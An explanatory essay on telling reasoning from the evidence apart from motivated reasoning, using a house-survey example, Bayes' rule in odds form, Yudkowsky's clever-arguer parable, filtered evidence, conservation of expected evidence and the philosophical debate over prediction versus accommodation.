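# How to tell whether you reasoned from the evidence or toward a conclusion you wanted

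## The question and the terms it needs

A person can weigh the evidence on a question and then reach a conclusion, or settle on a conclusion and then look for evidence that supports it. Psychologists study the second kind of reasoning as motivated reasoning and confirmation bias, and economists and philosophers have written about it too. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) called it "sham reasoning". *C.S. Peirce on “Sham Reasoning”* (Lyceum Institute, 2024) reproduces a passage in which he described people who check where a method will lead before they agree to follow it, so that "it is the conclusion which determines what the reasoning shall be". Such reasoning is hard to detect because the resulting argument can match, line for line, one that started from the evidence.

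Suppose a buyer has fallen for a house. She has visited twice and knows where the piano will go. Her surveyor then reports that the roof has a condition rating of 3, that there is a damp patch on the rear wall, and that he saw no sign of the structure moving. In the Level 3 home survey published by RICS, the professional body for surveyors in Britain, a 3 means a defect is serious or needs urgent attention. That evening she writes to her sister that the structure is sound, the damp comes from a leaking gutter, and a roofer will replace the roof for £12,000, which she can afford, so she is going ahead.

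In one possible account of how she reached her conclusion, she opened the report hoping to buy but not knowing whether she would. She had set a limit on repairs, and she rang the surveyor about the damp and got a price for the roof. If the surveyor had found cracks that were still widening, or the roofer had quoted £40,000, she would have pulled out, even though it would have made her miserable.

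In another account, she had decided to buy the house before she opened the file, and she read it looking for sentences that supported buying. She called the surveyor hoping to hear about the gutter and hung up once she had. She took the £12,000 quote as proof that she could afford the roof. If it had been £40,000, she would have decided it was time to borrow from her parents. If there had been cracks, she would have written in her message that old houses move.

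Her sister gets the same message in both cases, and every line of it can be true. But the report could have stopped the purchase in only one case.

Such reports do stop purchases. Fortune (2025) reported a survey in which 70.4% of agents at the American property company Redfin named inspection or repair issues as the cause of cancelled contracts, while 27.8% named the buyer's financing. But a buyer who no longer wants a house can search a report for a reason to withdraw, so the cancellations don't show that those buyers read with open minds. Reports also leave plenty of room for a hopeful reading. According to RICS's *Consumer views of home surveys*, buyers want a survey to help them proceed, negotiate or walk away, but they often cannot tell how urgent an "urgent" issue is.

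### Direction of inference, and some words that go with it

The two buyers differ in their *direction of inference*, which is whether the evidence determined the conclusion or the conclusion determined which evidence the person sought, kept and believed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, calls these forward and backward flow in the essay *Rationalization*. In forward flow, the reasoner starts from the evidence and works toward a conclusion they do not yet know. In backward flow, they start with the conclusion and only have to choose arguments to support it.

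The *bottom line* is the conclusion of an argument, which the arguer may have fixed before writing the argument. The term comes from Yudkowsky's *The Bottom Line* (2007), in which a hired arguer writes the conclusion at the foot of the page and then fills in the lines above. Knowing the conclusion before starting to write is not a fault in itself. A buyer who weighed the report carefully on Monday and writes to her sister on Tuesday already knows how her message will end. Whether she reasoned from the evidence depends on how she made the decision on Monday.

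*Rationalization* means constructing reasons for a conclusion that one reached on other grounds, which can be harmless. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, reserve the word for harmful cases, in which something with little bearing on the truth, such as self-interest, makes a person favour a conclusion and then skews the search for reasons. Their example of a harmless case is a study by an ice-cream lobby group that finds that eating a lot of ice cream adds three years to a person's life. A reader who looks for the flaw in the study has already concluded that it is bad, but has good grounds for thinking so.

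Schwitzgebel and Ellis also offer two questions as signs of the harmful kind, and both apply to the house buyer. Would she have been about as confident without these reasons? Would these reasons have satisfied her if she had not wanted the house? The philosophers treat the questions only as diagnostic, because even a determined buyer may give up when she cannot find a halfway plausible excuse, and a buyer who was only looking for excuses may find reasons that would satisfy anyone. Wishes can also influence a conclusion to different degrees, from making someone slightly too confident to producing all of her confidence.

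Some psychologists use "rationalization" differently. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) uses it to mean that a person acts first, then invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible, and often comes to hold them. For example, people rate a horse's chances higher after they have bet on it. Cushman argues that this process is useful on average because instincts, habits and social norms carry information that conscious reasoning can pick up this way. That defence is about actions already taken, so it does not automatically apply to the buyer, who has not signed anything yet.

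A reasoner with an *accuracy goal* aims to reach whatever conclusion is true, and a reasoner with a *directional goal* aims to reach one particular conclusion. Kunda (1990) organised the psychological evidence around this distinction in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. One person can have both goals at once. A directional goal also doesn't determine the direction of inference, since the buyer who would have pulled out over the cracks wanted the house as much as the buyer who would have explained them away.

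### Bayes' rule in odds form

To judge whether someone gave evidence too much or too little weight, we need a standard for the right weight. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability for calculating how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Its simplest version uses odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines the odds of a claim as the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a racehorse whose odds of winning are 7 to 5 has a 7 in 12 chance.

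The rule needs two inputs. The *prior* is the probability that a person gives to the claim before taking the evidence into account. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the claim is that the damp comes from the gutter, and the buyer initially thinks this as likely as not. Her prior is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The surveyor then tells her that the patch sits directly below a joint in the gutter. Say that 90 in every 100 damp patches from leaking gutters sit below a joint, as do 30 in every 100 patches with some other cause. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 1 by 3 gives 3 to 1, which is a probability of 3 in 4, or 75%.

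Counting gives the same answer. Of 100 gutter patches and 100 others, 120 sit below a joint, and 90 of those 120 come from gutters.

Suppose her sister once owned a house with a rotten wall, and so starts at odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. The same evidence moves her to 1 to 1, or 50%. The sisters have treated the evidence identically and still disagree, because they started with different odds. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change neither sister's odds. The seller's assurance that the wall is nothing to worry about probably has a ratio close to 1, since most sellers would give it whatever the state of the wall.

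The rule has no term for how much the buyer wants the house, so her wish can affect the answer only through the inputs. She might start with a more optimistic prior than her experience supports, or treat a ratio of 3 as if it were 10. Or she might do the arithmetic correctly but include only the findings she likes.

### Truth, argument and cause

People who accuse someone of reasoning backward tend to conflate three questions: whether the conclusion is true, whether the stated argument is good, and what caused the person to believe it. A conclusion can be true and the argument for it good even when the person believes it for some other reason. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, describes two jurors who have followed the same trial closely. Both therefore have good reason to think the defendant guilty, both do think so, and he is guilty. But Miss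 Knowit believes it because of the evidence, and Miss Not believes it because he looks suspicious. If the judge asked each of them for a written list of reasons, Miss Not's could be as good as Miss Knowit's. In Turri's view, only Miss Knowit knows that the man is guilty.

Miss Improper, a third juror, reasons from the right facts: the motive, the earlier threat, the eyewitnesses and the fingerprints on the weapon. But she thinks they point to guilt because of what she reads in her tea leaves. So a person has to weigh the evidence sensibly as well as consider it. The buyer who would have called any roofer's price affordable did not weigh it sensibly.

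Philosophers call the link between a belief and the reason someone holds it the *basing relation*. Most analyse it as some kind of causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, sets out an alternative that fits the house example better, in which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or give up the belief on losing that reason. For the house, the test is whether she would still buy without the £12,000 quotation.

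The philosopher Keith Lehrer devised a well-known problem case in 1971. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and a reading indicates that the client is innocent of the eighth. The lawyer then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated argument that really does show this. But the lawyer, like everyone else, badly wants the case closed, and only faith in the cards, not the argument, can overcome that wish. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman, another philosopher, was unconvinced, because he thought that if the cards alone fix the belief, the lawyer does not know. They disagree about whether the lawyer knows, but the client is innocent on either view, and anyone who can follow the argument can see that he is.

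The motive behind a piece of reasoning doesn't guarantee that its conclusion is true or false. A house buyer whose only goal is accuracy can still misunderstand the surveyor, write down a poor argument and buy a house with a rotten wall.

### The genetic fallacy

Logic textbooks use the term *genetic fallacy* for judging a claim by how someone came to believe it. For example, someone might reason that a buyer only believes the roof is in good shape because she wants the house, so the roof must be worse than she says. *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement, 2002) gives the standard explanation of why this is a mistake, which is that the truth of a belief depends on its content. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true, whether eyesight or a blow to the head produced it. Likewise, an argument with valid logic and true premises is sound whatever the motives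 of the person who offers it.

Klement also shows that an unreliable process doesn't make a belief probably false, even though a reliable one, such as looking at a medium-sized object from a few feet away in daylight, makes it probably true. Klement's examples of unreliable processes are wishful thinking and the magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random and so is still right half the time. A belief's origin counts against the belief itself only if the process is *anti-reliable*, meaning that it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks such processes are rare.

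The same point can be made with odds. If wishing alone produced the buyer's belief that the roof is fine, she would have believed it whether or not it was true, so her belief has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Her sister should return to the odds she would have given without the message, and not go lower. There may be exceptions, but they need their own argument. For example, if charming houses tend to be old, and old houses tend to have bad roofs, then the buyer's being charmed is faint evidence of a bad roof.

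Origins matter more to someone who cannot check the evidence directly. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky finds the textbook rule strange at first sight, because it is hard to see what besides their origins could make beliefs reliable. The buyer trusts her surveyor about the roof because the surveyor inspected it. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) applies a similar thought to religion. It argues that the psychological origins of belief in God would be irrelevant if there were incontrovertible direct evidence for God, but are relevant because there is none. This is compatible with Klement's point as long as discovering a belief's origins only removes support for it, and any remaining support depends on the other evidence. The buyer's sister can ignore the buyer's state of mind if she has the full report, because she can read the pages on the roof herself.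 If she has only the buyer's message, she has to consider that state of mind when judging how far to trust it.

A badly reached conclusion is also evidence about how the person will make the next decision. In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a driver with squealing brakes who does not want to pay for new ones, and so looks for reasons why the car might be fine. The car might be fine this time, but the driver followed the rule "Never repair anything expensive", and over the years will be right about as often as that rule is. Yudkowsky offers this as a caution about one's own thinking and warns against using it to dismiss other people's conclusions. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that being quick to assume others are rationalizing can itself be a rationalization for dismissing their views.

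## What makes a conclusion depend on the evidence

In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky tells a parable about two boxes before he discusses the driver with the squealing brakes. The parable shows why good arguments cannot make a conclusion reliable if someone chose it for reasons unrelated to the truth.

### The clever arguer and the curious inquirer

Two sealed boxes, A and B, are up for auction, and exactly one of them contains a diamond. Both have outward signs of what is inside, but none is known to be perfectly reliable. Boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty boxes to have a blue stamp, and it may be that no box with a diamond is ever shiny. A clever arguer offers to make the case for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B bids higher. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then writes above it that box B has a blue stamp,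 box A is shiny, and box B is lighter. The arguer leaves out any signs that favour box A.

A second person, the curious inquirer, lists all the signs on both boxes and works out what they imply before she writes at the bottom that box B has an 85% chance of holding the diamond.

Yudkowsky's reasoning about the two sheets goes roughly like this:

1. A written conclusion is evidence about the boxes only to the extent that it would tend to differ if the diamond were in the other box.
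2. The bidding decided which conclusion the arguer wrote.
3. The arguer writes in ink, so from then on neither the conclusion nor the diamond changes.
4. Therefore nothing the arguer adds to the sheet afterwards can change how often such conclusions are right.

In 1,000 such auctions, with owners who cannot read the signs and whose bids are therefore unrelated to where the diamond is, the arguer's bottom line would name the right box about 500 times. Adding a dozen excellent lines to every sheet would not change that number. The inquirer would do better because, if she reads the signs correctly, box B would hold the diamond in about 85% of the auctions where she writes 85%.

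Even under the second premise, the arguer's conclusion can be evidence. Yudkowsky allows that owners with a good case might be more willing to hire an advocate, which would make the conclusion some evidence for box B, or that owners who fear their box is empty might bid more, which would make it some evidence against. In both cases the evidence would come from who bid, and the lines above the conclusion would add nothing to it.

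The argument applies only to the conclusion at the bottom of the sheet. Box B does have a blue stamp, and the stamp is evidence no matter who mentions it.

### The counterfactual test

The parable suggests that we can test the direction of inference by asking whether different evidence would have led to a different conclusion. If the signs on the boxes had been different, the inquirer would have written another number, but the arguer would have written the same sentence. The two house buyers differ in the same way, since one would have backed out after a £40,000 quote for the roof, while the other would have asked her parents for a loan.

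Almost any conclusion would change if the evidence were different enough. Even the determined buyer would pull out if the house burned down. So the test should be how far the conclusion would move in response to evidence that ought to move it. For example, the position of the damp patch should raise the buyer's confidence in the gutter explanation from 50% to 75%. If it would only have risen to 55%, her conclusion depends too weakly on the evidence.

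A conclusion also passes the test if the person would otherwise have reached no conclusion, even if they could not have reached the opposite one. Abram Demski, in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019), gives the example of checking whether one is dreaming. Demski can look around while awake, consider the question properly and conclude with confidence that this is not a dream, but almost never manages to carry out the check while asleep. The check therefore practically never gives the answer "dreaming", but completing it is still good evidence of being awake, because a sleeper would almost never get that far.

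Backup causes pose a harder problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with a five-legged table that rests on its four corner legs but could stand on the centre leg alone. Similarly, a third buyer reads the survey fairly and decides to buy because the house is sound, but she longs for the house so much that she would have bought it even if the survey had been terrible. She fails the counterfactual test even though the evidence caused her decision.

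The right verdict seems to depend on what one wants to know. The actual cause of her conclusion matters more for judging whether she reasoned well on this occasion, while the counterfactual matters more for judging how useful her conclusion is to someone else. She would have sent her sister the same cheerful message whether the roof was sound or rotten, so her sister can't learn anything about the roof from it.

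### Why the order in time is a poor guide

A conclusion can come before the evidence and still depend on it, so the parable isn't a rule about which comes first. Suppose the buyer guesses on her first visit, before any inspection, that the damp comes from the gutter. She then asks the surveyor where the patch is, and would have dropped the guess if it had been nowhere near a joint. By the time she writes to her sister, her belief depends on the surveyor's answer.

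The reverse also happens. Miss Not, the juror who convicts on looks, sat through the entire trial before making up her mind.

Some philosophers who work on the basing relation hold that a reason can support a belief by sustaining it, even if the reason did not produce the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a rope holding up a hanging plant. The rope need not have been there when the plant arrived. On a recent account by the philosopher Ru Ye, a person can also form a belief first and base it on a reason later.

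In *Rationalization*, Yudkowsky applies the distinction to a scientist with a pet hypothesis. The scientist might set out to find an experiment that proves it, or might design experiments out of curiosity, without knowing which way the results will push. The hypothesis comes first either way, and Yudkowsky objects only to the first approach. (Whether data count for less when someone built the hypothesis to fit them is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

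### Evidence that someone has selected

Every sign on the clever arguer's sheet is real, but if a listener takes each one at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make her believe anything. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, resolves this by pointing out that she has observed a speaker with a particular way of choosing what to report mention the signs, rather than the signs themselves. Such signs are *filtered evidence*, meaning evidence that reaches a person only after something has selected it for the side it supports.

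Suppose there are five signs, each of which points to box B with probability 0.6 if the diamond is in B and 0.4 if it is in A. The signs are independent given the diamond's location. The listener starts out 50% confident that the diamond is in B, and she knows that the arguer will mention every sign that points to B and no others. The arguer mentions exactly three.

Each of the three signs has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 divided by 0.4, or 1.5. If she counts only those, her odds are

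1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375 to 1, or 77%.

But she also knows that the other two signs must point to A, because the arguer would have mentioned them otherwise. Each of those has a ratio of 0.4 divided by 0.6, or 2/3. Including them gives

3.375 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

The same calculation works for any number of signs:

| Signs the arguer mentions | Probability of box B, at face value | Probability of box B, allowing for the missing signs |
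|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 60% | 23% |
| 2 | 69% | 40% |
| 3 | 77% | 60% |
| 4 | 84% | 77% |
| 5 | 88% | 88% |

If an arguer can find only two signs for box B, the listener should think that the diamond is probably in A, even though both signs favour B.

In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky says that a listener's confidence should rise with each point the arguer makes, then drop sharply when the arguer says "Therefore", because she then learns that no more points are coming. With five signs, her probability rises from 50% to 52% after the first, 58% after the second and 68% after the third, when a fourth and fifth may still follow. It falls to 60% when the arguer stops there.

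All of this depends on how the arguer chooses which signs to report. If the arguer had time to mention only three, hearing three signs for B would justify 68% confidence in B, since the other two might point either way. If someone had picked three of the five signs before looking at any of them, and all three had pointed to B, the face-value answer of 77% would be correct.

Yudkowsky imagines a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If this person would have reported those three flips however they landed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the person reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. Zack M. Davis, in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard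 of Her* (2019), converts these odds to an 89% and a 6% probability that the coin favours heads. Davis adds that selective reports never mislead an ideal reasoner who knows the reporter's rule, but can badly mislead one who is mistaken about it.

The Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, also shows that a conclusion depends on how the evidence was produced. One of three rooms contains $100,000. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room. If the host always opens another door with an empty room behind it, the contestant should switch to door 3. If the host always opens door 2, whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally good. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the money, switching always loses.

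One remedy for a filter is a second filter that works in the opposite direction. If the owner of box A also hires an arguer, who mentions the other two signs, the listener hears all five and can reach 60% without guessing at motives. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on this, since either the prosecution or the defence has a reason to bring up any given fact. He thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are two boxes, but doubts that this carries over to questions with many possible answers.

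He also warns against dismissing an argument merely because someone selected it. A person who knows a subject well enough to be annoyed by an opposing argument probably knows her own side's best points. So she can't discount the inconvenient fact by assuming that the speaker is hiding other good points in her favour.

People also filter evidence for themselves. The house buyer who hung up as soon as she heard about the gutter selected her evidence just as the arguer did. Her sister could correct for this if she knew how the call had ended. The buyer would find this harder if she remembered the call as everything the surveyor had to say, because she would then be wrong about how her evidence was selected.

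### Conservation of expected evidence

The listener who takes signs at face value could discover the flaw in her reasoning before the arguer speaks. In the table, her probability for box B never goes down, whatever she hears. She starts at 50% and, weighting each row by how likely it is, can expect to end at 72% on average. The listener who allows for missing signs can expect to end at exactly 50%.

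The second listener is obeying a law of probability that Yudkowsky named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). The average of the probabilities a person might hold after looking at some evidence, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, must equal the probability she holds now. If H is the hypothesis and E is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, then

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not E) × P(not E)

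So if finding E would raise the buyer's confidence in H, failing to find it must lower it. In the damp patch example, 120 of the 200 patches sit below a joint, so she has a 60% chance of finding a joint, which would raise her confidence that the gutter is the cause to 75%. If there is no joint, only 10 of the remaining 80 patches are gutter patches, so her confidence falls to 12.5%. The average, weighted by the chance of each result, is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 12.5%, which equals the 50% she started with.

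Accusers in witch trials broke this law, with terrible results. Yudkowsky cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They treated a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a good one, since they said witches try to seem virtuous. They also took both fear and calm in prison as proof. Spee had seen enough trials to know that opposite facts led to the same conclusion, but anyone who watched a single trial would have heard only one of each pair of arguments, and it might have sounded reasonable.

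Demski points out that a person can often predict which way her beliefs will move. This is consistent with the law, which requires only that the possible changes, weighted by their probabilities, balance out. Someone who is nearly sure that a rule has no exceptions should expect the next observation to make her slightly surer, with a small chance that a counterexample will destroy the belief.

*The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an analyst compares two hypotheses: that a process succeeds exactly half the time, and that its success rate could be anything. The analyst starts by giving them equal probability. Five successes in a row raise the probability of the second hypothesis to 84%. The analyst now gives a sixth success a probability of about 80%, and it would raise that figure by about 6 percentage points. A failure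 has a probability of about 20% and would lower it by about 24 points. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel.

Yudkowsky concludes that you can't seek evidence that will confirm a theory, only evidence that will test it. The buyer can hope that the surveyor will blame the gutter, but if that would reassure her, she has to worry if he doesn't.

Conservation of expected evidence rules out counting every possible result in your favour, but it doesn't rule out ignoring the evidence. A buyer who is 90% sure that the house is sound, and who would stay at 90% whatever the surveyor told her, satisfies the equation, since the average of 90% and 90% is 90%. To detect this, one has to ask the counterfactual question of whether a different survey result would have changed her estimate.

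### Three objections

*Against the Bottom Line* (2012), by a reader writing as gRR, argues that nobody can reason in the way the parable recommends. gRR reports reaching a conclusion first, by intuition, then looking for reasoning that supports it, and then checking for flaws and changing or discarding whatever is defective. gRR says an argument without a conclusion to aim at "does not go anywhere". The harm from bias comes during the check, when people stop looking for flaws too early, or keep trying to repair the favoured conclusion without giving its rivals the same help.

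This is one person's report of how thinking feels, although some psychological theories also hold that intuition precedes reasons. Even if it is true of everyone, it is an objection to the rule about sequence, not to the counterfactual test. One reply argued that a conclusion the person may still reject is not yet a bottom line, because the process that produces the bottom line is still running. gRR accepted this, but complained elsewhere in the discussion that it was a liberal reading of Yudkowsky's text. The complaint seems fair, since readers can easily mistake the arguer's fault in the parable for writing the last line first.

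Another reply describes a case. The writer had an important and messy decision to make, picked one option more or less at random, and spent hours defending it in imaginary arguments with family, friends and colleagues. It proved exhausting to defend. The other option was easier, some of the arguments for it were compelling, and the writer switched. This person started with a conclusion and argued for it as hard as possible, and the arguments still changed the outcome. (The writer did worry that the imaginary critics had favoured the least shameful choice over the best one.)

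The second objection is that people seldom commit fully to a conclusion before arguing for it. A commenter on *The Bottom Line* suggested that they start with a tentative conclusion, let it bias their argument, and then revise it partway toward what the evidence supports. Suppose someone starts at 65 when an unbiased reading of the evidence would give 45, and ends up at 55. The result is still wrong, but closer than the first guess. The commenter thought that repeating this over many years could remove nearly all of the bias, as often happens in science and philosophy.

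This seems right as a description, and it makes dependence on the evidence a matter of degree. If this person always moves halfway, then evidence that supported 25 instead of 45 would have led to a conclusion of 45 instead of 55, so the conclusion changes half as much as the number the evidence supports. It is less certain that repetition helps. Moving halfway repeatedly would give 55, 50, 47.5 and so on, but only if each round includes a fresh and fair look at the evidence. If the pencilled number also affects which evidence the person looks at, the process could settle well above 45.

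A paid advocate may give a sound argument. As one participant in the discussion of *Against the Bottom Line* observed, a mathematical proof is no less correct because somebody set out to find it. Demski used to ignore clever arguers, with an exception for proofs, but came to think this was a mistake. Demski now recommends estimating how good a case the arguer could be expected to make, given that they select what to present, and updating on how the actual case differs from that estimate. An estate agent who answers a question about the wall with an engineer's report has done better than expected. One who says that the house has stood for a hundred years has done worse, and the buyer should worry more.

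The example of the five signs shows how much of Yudkowsky's claim still holds. If the bids are unrelated to where the diamond is, the arguer's bottom line is right half the time. A listener who takes the signs at face value never has a reason to prefer the other box, so if she follows the arguer, she is also right half the time. But a listener who knows the reporting rule can choose box B when she hears three or more signs and box A when she hears fewer. She will then be right 68% of the time, which is the best the curious inquirer can do after seeing all five signs.

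So the arguer's sheet can be as useful to an informed listener as an honest one. Yudkowsky's claim holds only for the conclusion at the bottom and for anyone who relies on it, including an arguer who bets on box B and the house buyer once nothing the surveyor could tell her would change her mind.

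## Whether evidence counts for more when the hypothesis came first

The house buyer guessed before the survey that the damp came from the gutter, and the surveyor then told her that the patch was directly below a joint. Suppose instead that she thought of the gutter only after hearing where the patch was. The arithmetic so far gives the same result, because the patch's position has a likelihood ratio of 3 in both cases. Many people would still find the gutter explanation more convincing in the first case.

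A hypothesis *accommodates* data if someone built it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without having been built to. *Predictivism* is the view that data support a hypothesis more strongly when it predicted them than when it accommodated them. This view is relevant to anyone who worries about starting from a conclusion, because it seems to recommend doing that.

### Whewell, Mill and Keynes

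The English philosopher William Whewell thought that a theory that successfully predicted something surprising had to be true, because luck could not explain its success. John Stuart Mill replied in 1843 that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar", and found it strange that scientific thinkers gave them much weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) also cites the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" and explained why it looks real.

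Keynes's explanation is that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it. If the buyer thought of the gutter before the survey, she may have seen water pouring over its edge in the rain. If that put her odds at 2 to 1 before she heard about the joint, the joint raises them to 6 to 1, or 86%. Starting from even odds, she would have reached only 3 to 1, or 75%. The extra confidence comes from the water she saw, since the joint triples her odds either way. If she was only guessing, Keynes thought, having guessed first adds nothing.

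Colin Howson, a philosopher who took Keynes's side, extended the point to adjusted theories. Suppose two theories each start with a probability of 20%. One implies that an instrument will read 7. The other implies only that it will show a whole number from 1 to 10, with each equally likely. The instrument reads 7, and a supporter of the second theory adds the detail that the number is 7. Both theories now fit the reading perfectly, but the detailed version started at only 2%, a tenth of the original theory's 20%, so it is still ten times less probable than its rival. The same would be true if the supporter had picked 7 before anyone looked at the instrument. The detailed version is therefore less probable because the original theory allowed ten readings, not because the supporter added the detail afterwards.

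### Order in time and use in construction

The philosophers of science Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos counted a prediction as novel only if people did not already know it to be true when the theory appeared. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slowly over time, in a way that did not follow straightforwardly from Newton's theory. Einstein's general theory of relativity correctly accounted for the shift, but astronomers had known about it long before, so the shift was not a novel prediction by this definition. It seems odd that Mercury's orbit should support Einstein's theory less because astronomers had already measured it.

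In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed looking at how the theorist built the theory. On this view, Mercury's orbit counts as a successful prediction if Einstein did not use it to build general relativity, however old the observations were. Most recent writers use roughly this criterion, and the definitions above follow them.

Scholars still dispute whether Einstein used Mercury's orbit to develop general relativity. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate by Douglas and Magnus (2013), lists this among the contested historical cases, with Zahar on one side and John Earman and Clark Glymour on the other. Archives alone would not settle the question, because a theorist who knows a fact may tailor a theory to it without noticing. Some philosophers therefore ask instead whether the theorist knew the fact at all.

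Jarrett Leplin, a philosopher who gives novel predictions great weight, objected that a theorist's hopes and intentions don't seem to bear on how good the theory is. Judging the theory by them would be the genetic fallacy again. This objection explains why few philosophers now defend *strong predictivism*, which holds that prediction is better in itself. *Weak predictivism* holds that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters, such as a reliable method or a theory that nobody has adjusted too much to fit the data.

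### The null support thesis

The most extreme form of predictivism is the *null support thesis*, which says that data never support a hypothesis built to fit them. Ronald Giere defended it in 1984, arguing that such data "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

Howson's counterexample is an urn containing black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. Someone repeatedly draws a ticket, notes its colour, and puts it back. Suppose 300 of 1,000 draws are black, and the person then proposes that between 27% and 33% of the tickets are black. They got this hypothesis entirely from the draws, and the draws support it very well, because a sample of 1,000 will land within three percentage points of the true proportion at least 94 times in 100, whatever that proportion is.

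The philosopher Deborah Mayo found the mistake in Giere's argument. A hypothesis built from the data will fit them "no matter what", but this can mean no matter what the data are, or no matter whether the hypothesis is true. Mayo's example is a teacher who averages a class's test scores and concludes that the class average is that number. Whatever the scores were, the teacher's conclusion would have fitted them, but it could hardly have fitted them and been false.

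The urn hypothesis passes the counterfactual test from the previous section. If 600 draws had been black, the person would have said 57% to 63%. The person takes all the draws as given and fits the conclusion to them, while a clever arguer starts with a conclusion and picks evidence to suit it. So building a hypothesis to fit all the data can be a good way of reasoning from the evidence.

Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that the thesis also has an absurd consequence. Suppose a hypothesis has predicted a long run of data, and a scientist then modifies it to cover one more result while keeping the old successes. Because the scientist built the new version to fit all the data, it would have no support, while the old version would keep all of its support despite getting the last result wrong.

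The urn example does assume that each draw has the same chance of being black. The draws fix the number but do little to show that this assumption is correct. John Worrall generalises this. Physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bright and dark bands it makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support the claim that sodium light is a wave of that length, but only for someone with independent reason to think that light is a wave. If the theory, with its wavelength now fixed, also gives the correct result for a different experiment, that result supports the wave theory itself. Worrall's test is whether the theorist *needed* the data to fill in the theory, and someone can check this without knowing what the theorist was thinking.

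The *problem of old evidence*, which Glymour raised in 1980 as an objection to Bayesian accounts of science, seems to bring back the null support thesis. Once the buyer is certain that the patch is below a joint, she gives that fact a probability of 1. A fact with probability 1 can't change her other probabilities, so the joint apparently can't support anything. Howson's answer was to ask how the fact would affect someone who didn't yet know it. Without knowing about the joint, the buyer would give the gutter explanation odds of 1 to 1. With the joint, she gives it 3 to 1, so the joint supports that explanation however long she has known about it. There is a large literature on how to make this answer precise, but the problem applies to everything a person already knows, including old facts that a theory predicted in Zahar's sense.

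### Ninety-nine coin tosses

The philosopher Patrick Maher gave an influential example of weak predictivism in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988). A man watches 99 tosses of a coin, which come up in no apparent pattern. He writes the results down and adds that the 100th will be heads. A woman writes down the same 100 results before anyone has tossed the coin, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Nearly everyone would trust her prediction of the last toss more than his.

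Maher assumes for simplicity that a method of forecasting is either completely reliable or no better than guessing. A guesser has a 1 in 2⁹⁹ chance of getting 99 tosses right, or about 1 in 630 billion billion billion. Suppose we had put the odds that the woman had a reliable method at one to a billion billion. Her success is 2⁹⁹ times as probable if she has one as if she is guessing, so the odds become about 630 billion to 1 in favour, and we should be almost certain of heads.

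The man would have copied out the 99 results correctly whether or not he had any method, so his sheet has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds that he has a reliable method stay at one to a billion billion, and the chance of heads on the last toss stays at 50%.

The effect is smaller with fewer tosses. If we start at odds of 1 to 1,000,000 that she has a reliable method, ten correct predictions bring the odds to about 1 to 1,000, twenty to about even, and thirty to about 1,000 to 1.

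These figures assume that she was the only person making predictions. Douglas and Magnus describe a variation by Eric Barnes in which many people forecast coin tosses and the successful one looks more like a lottery winner. If a million people guess at 20 tosses, about one of them on average will get all 20 right. Someone who sees only that person's predictions is seeing filtered evidence. The same applies if one person guesses the whole sequence a million times and remembers only the correct guess.

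Marc Lange changed the example in another way. Suppose the 99 tosses had strictly alternated, tails, heads, tails, heads, and both people continue the pattern by saying that the 100th will be heads. We now trust the man about as much as the woman, even though he saw the tosses first. Lange concludes that the order itself doesn't matter. In the original case, the man's list looks like 100 unconnected claims, so getting 99 of them right gives us no reason to trust the last. The woman's success suggests that something we haven't noticed connects the claims, but in the alternating list the connection is obvious.

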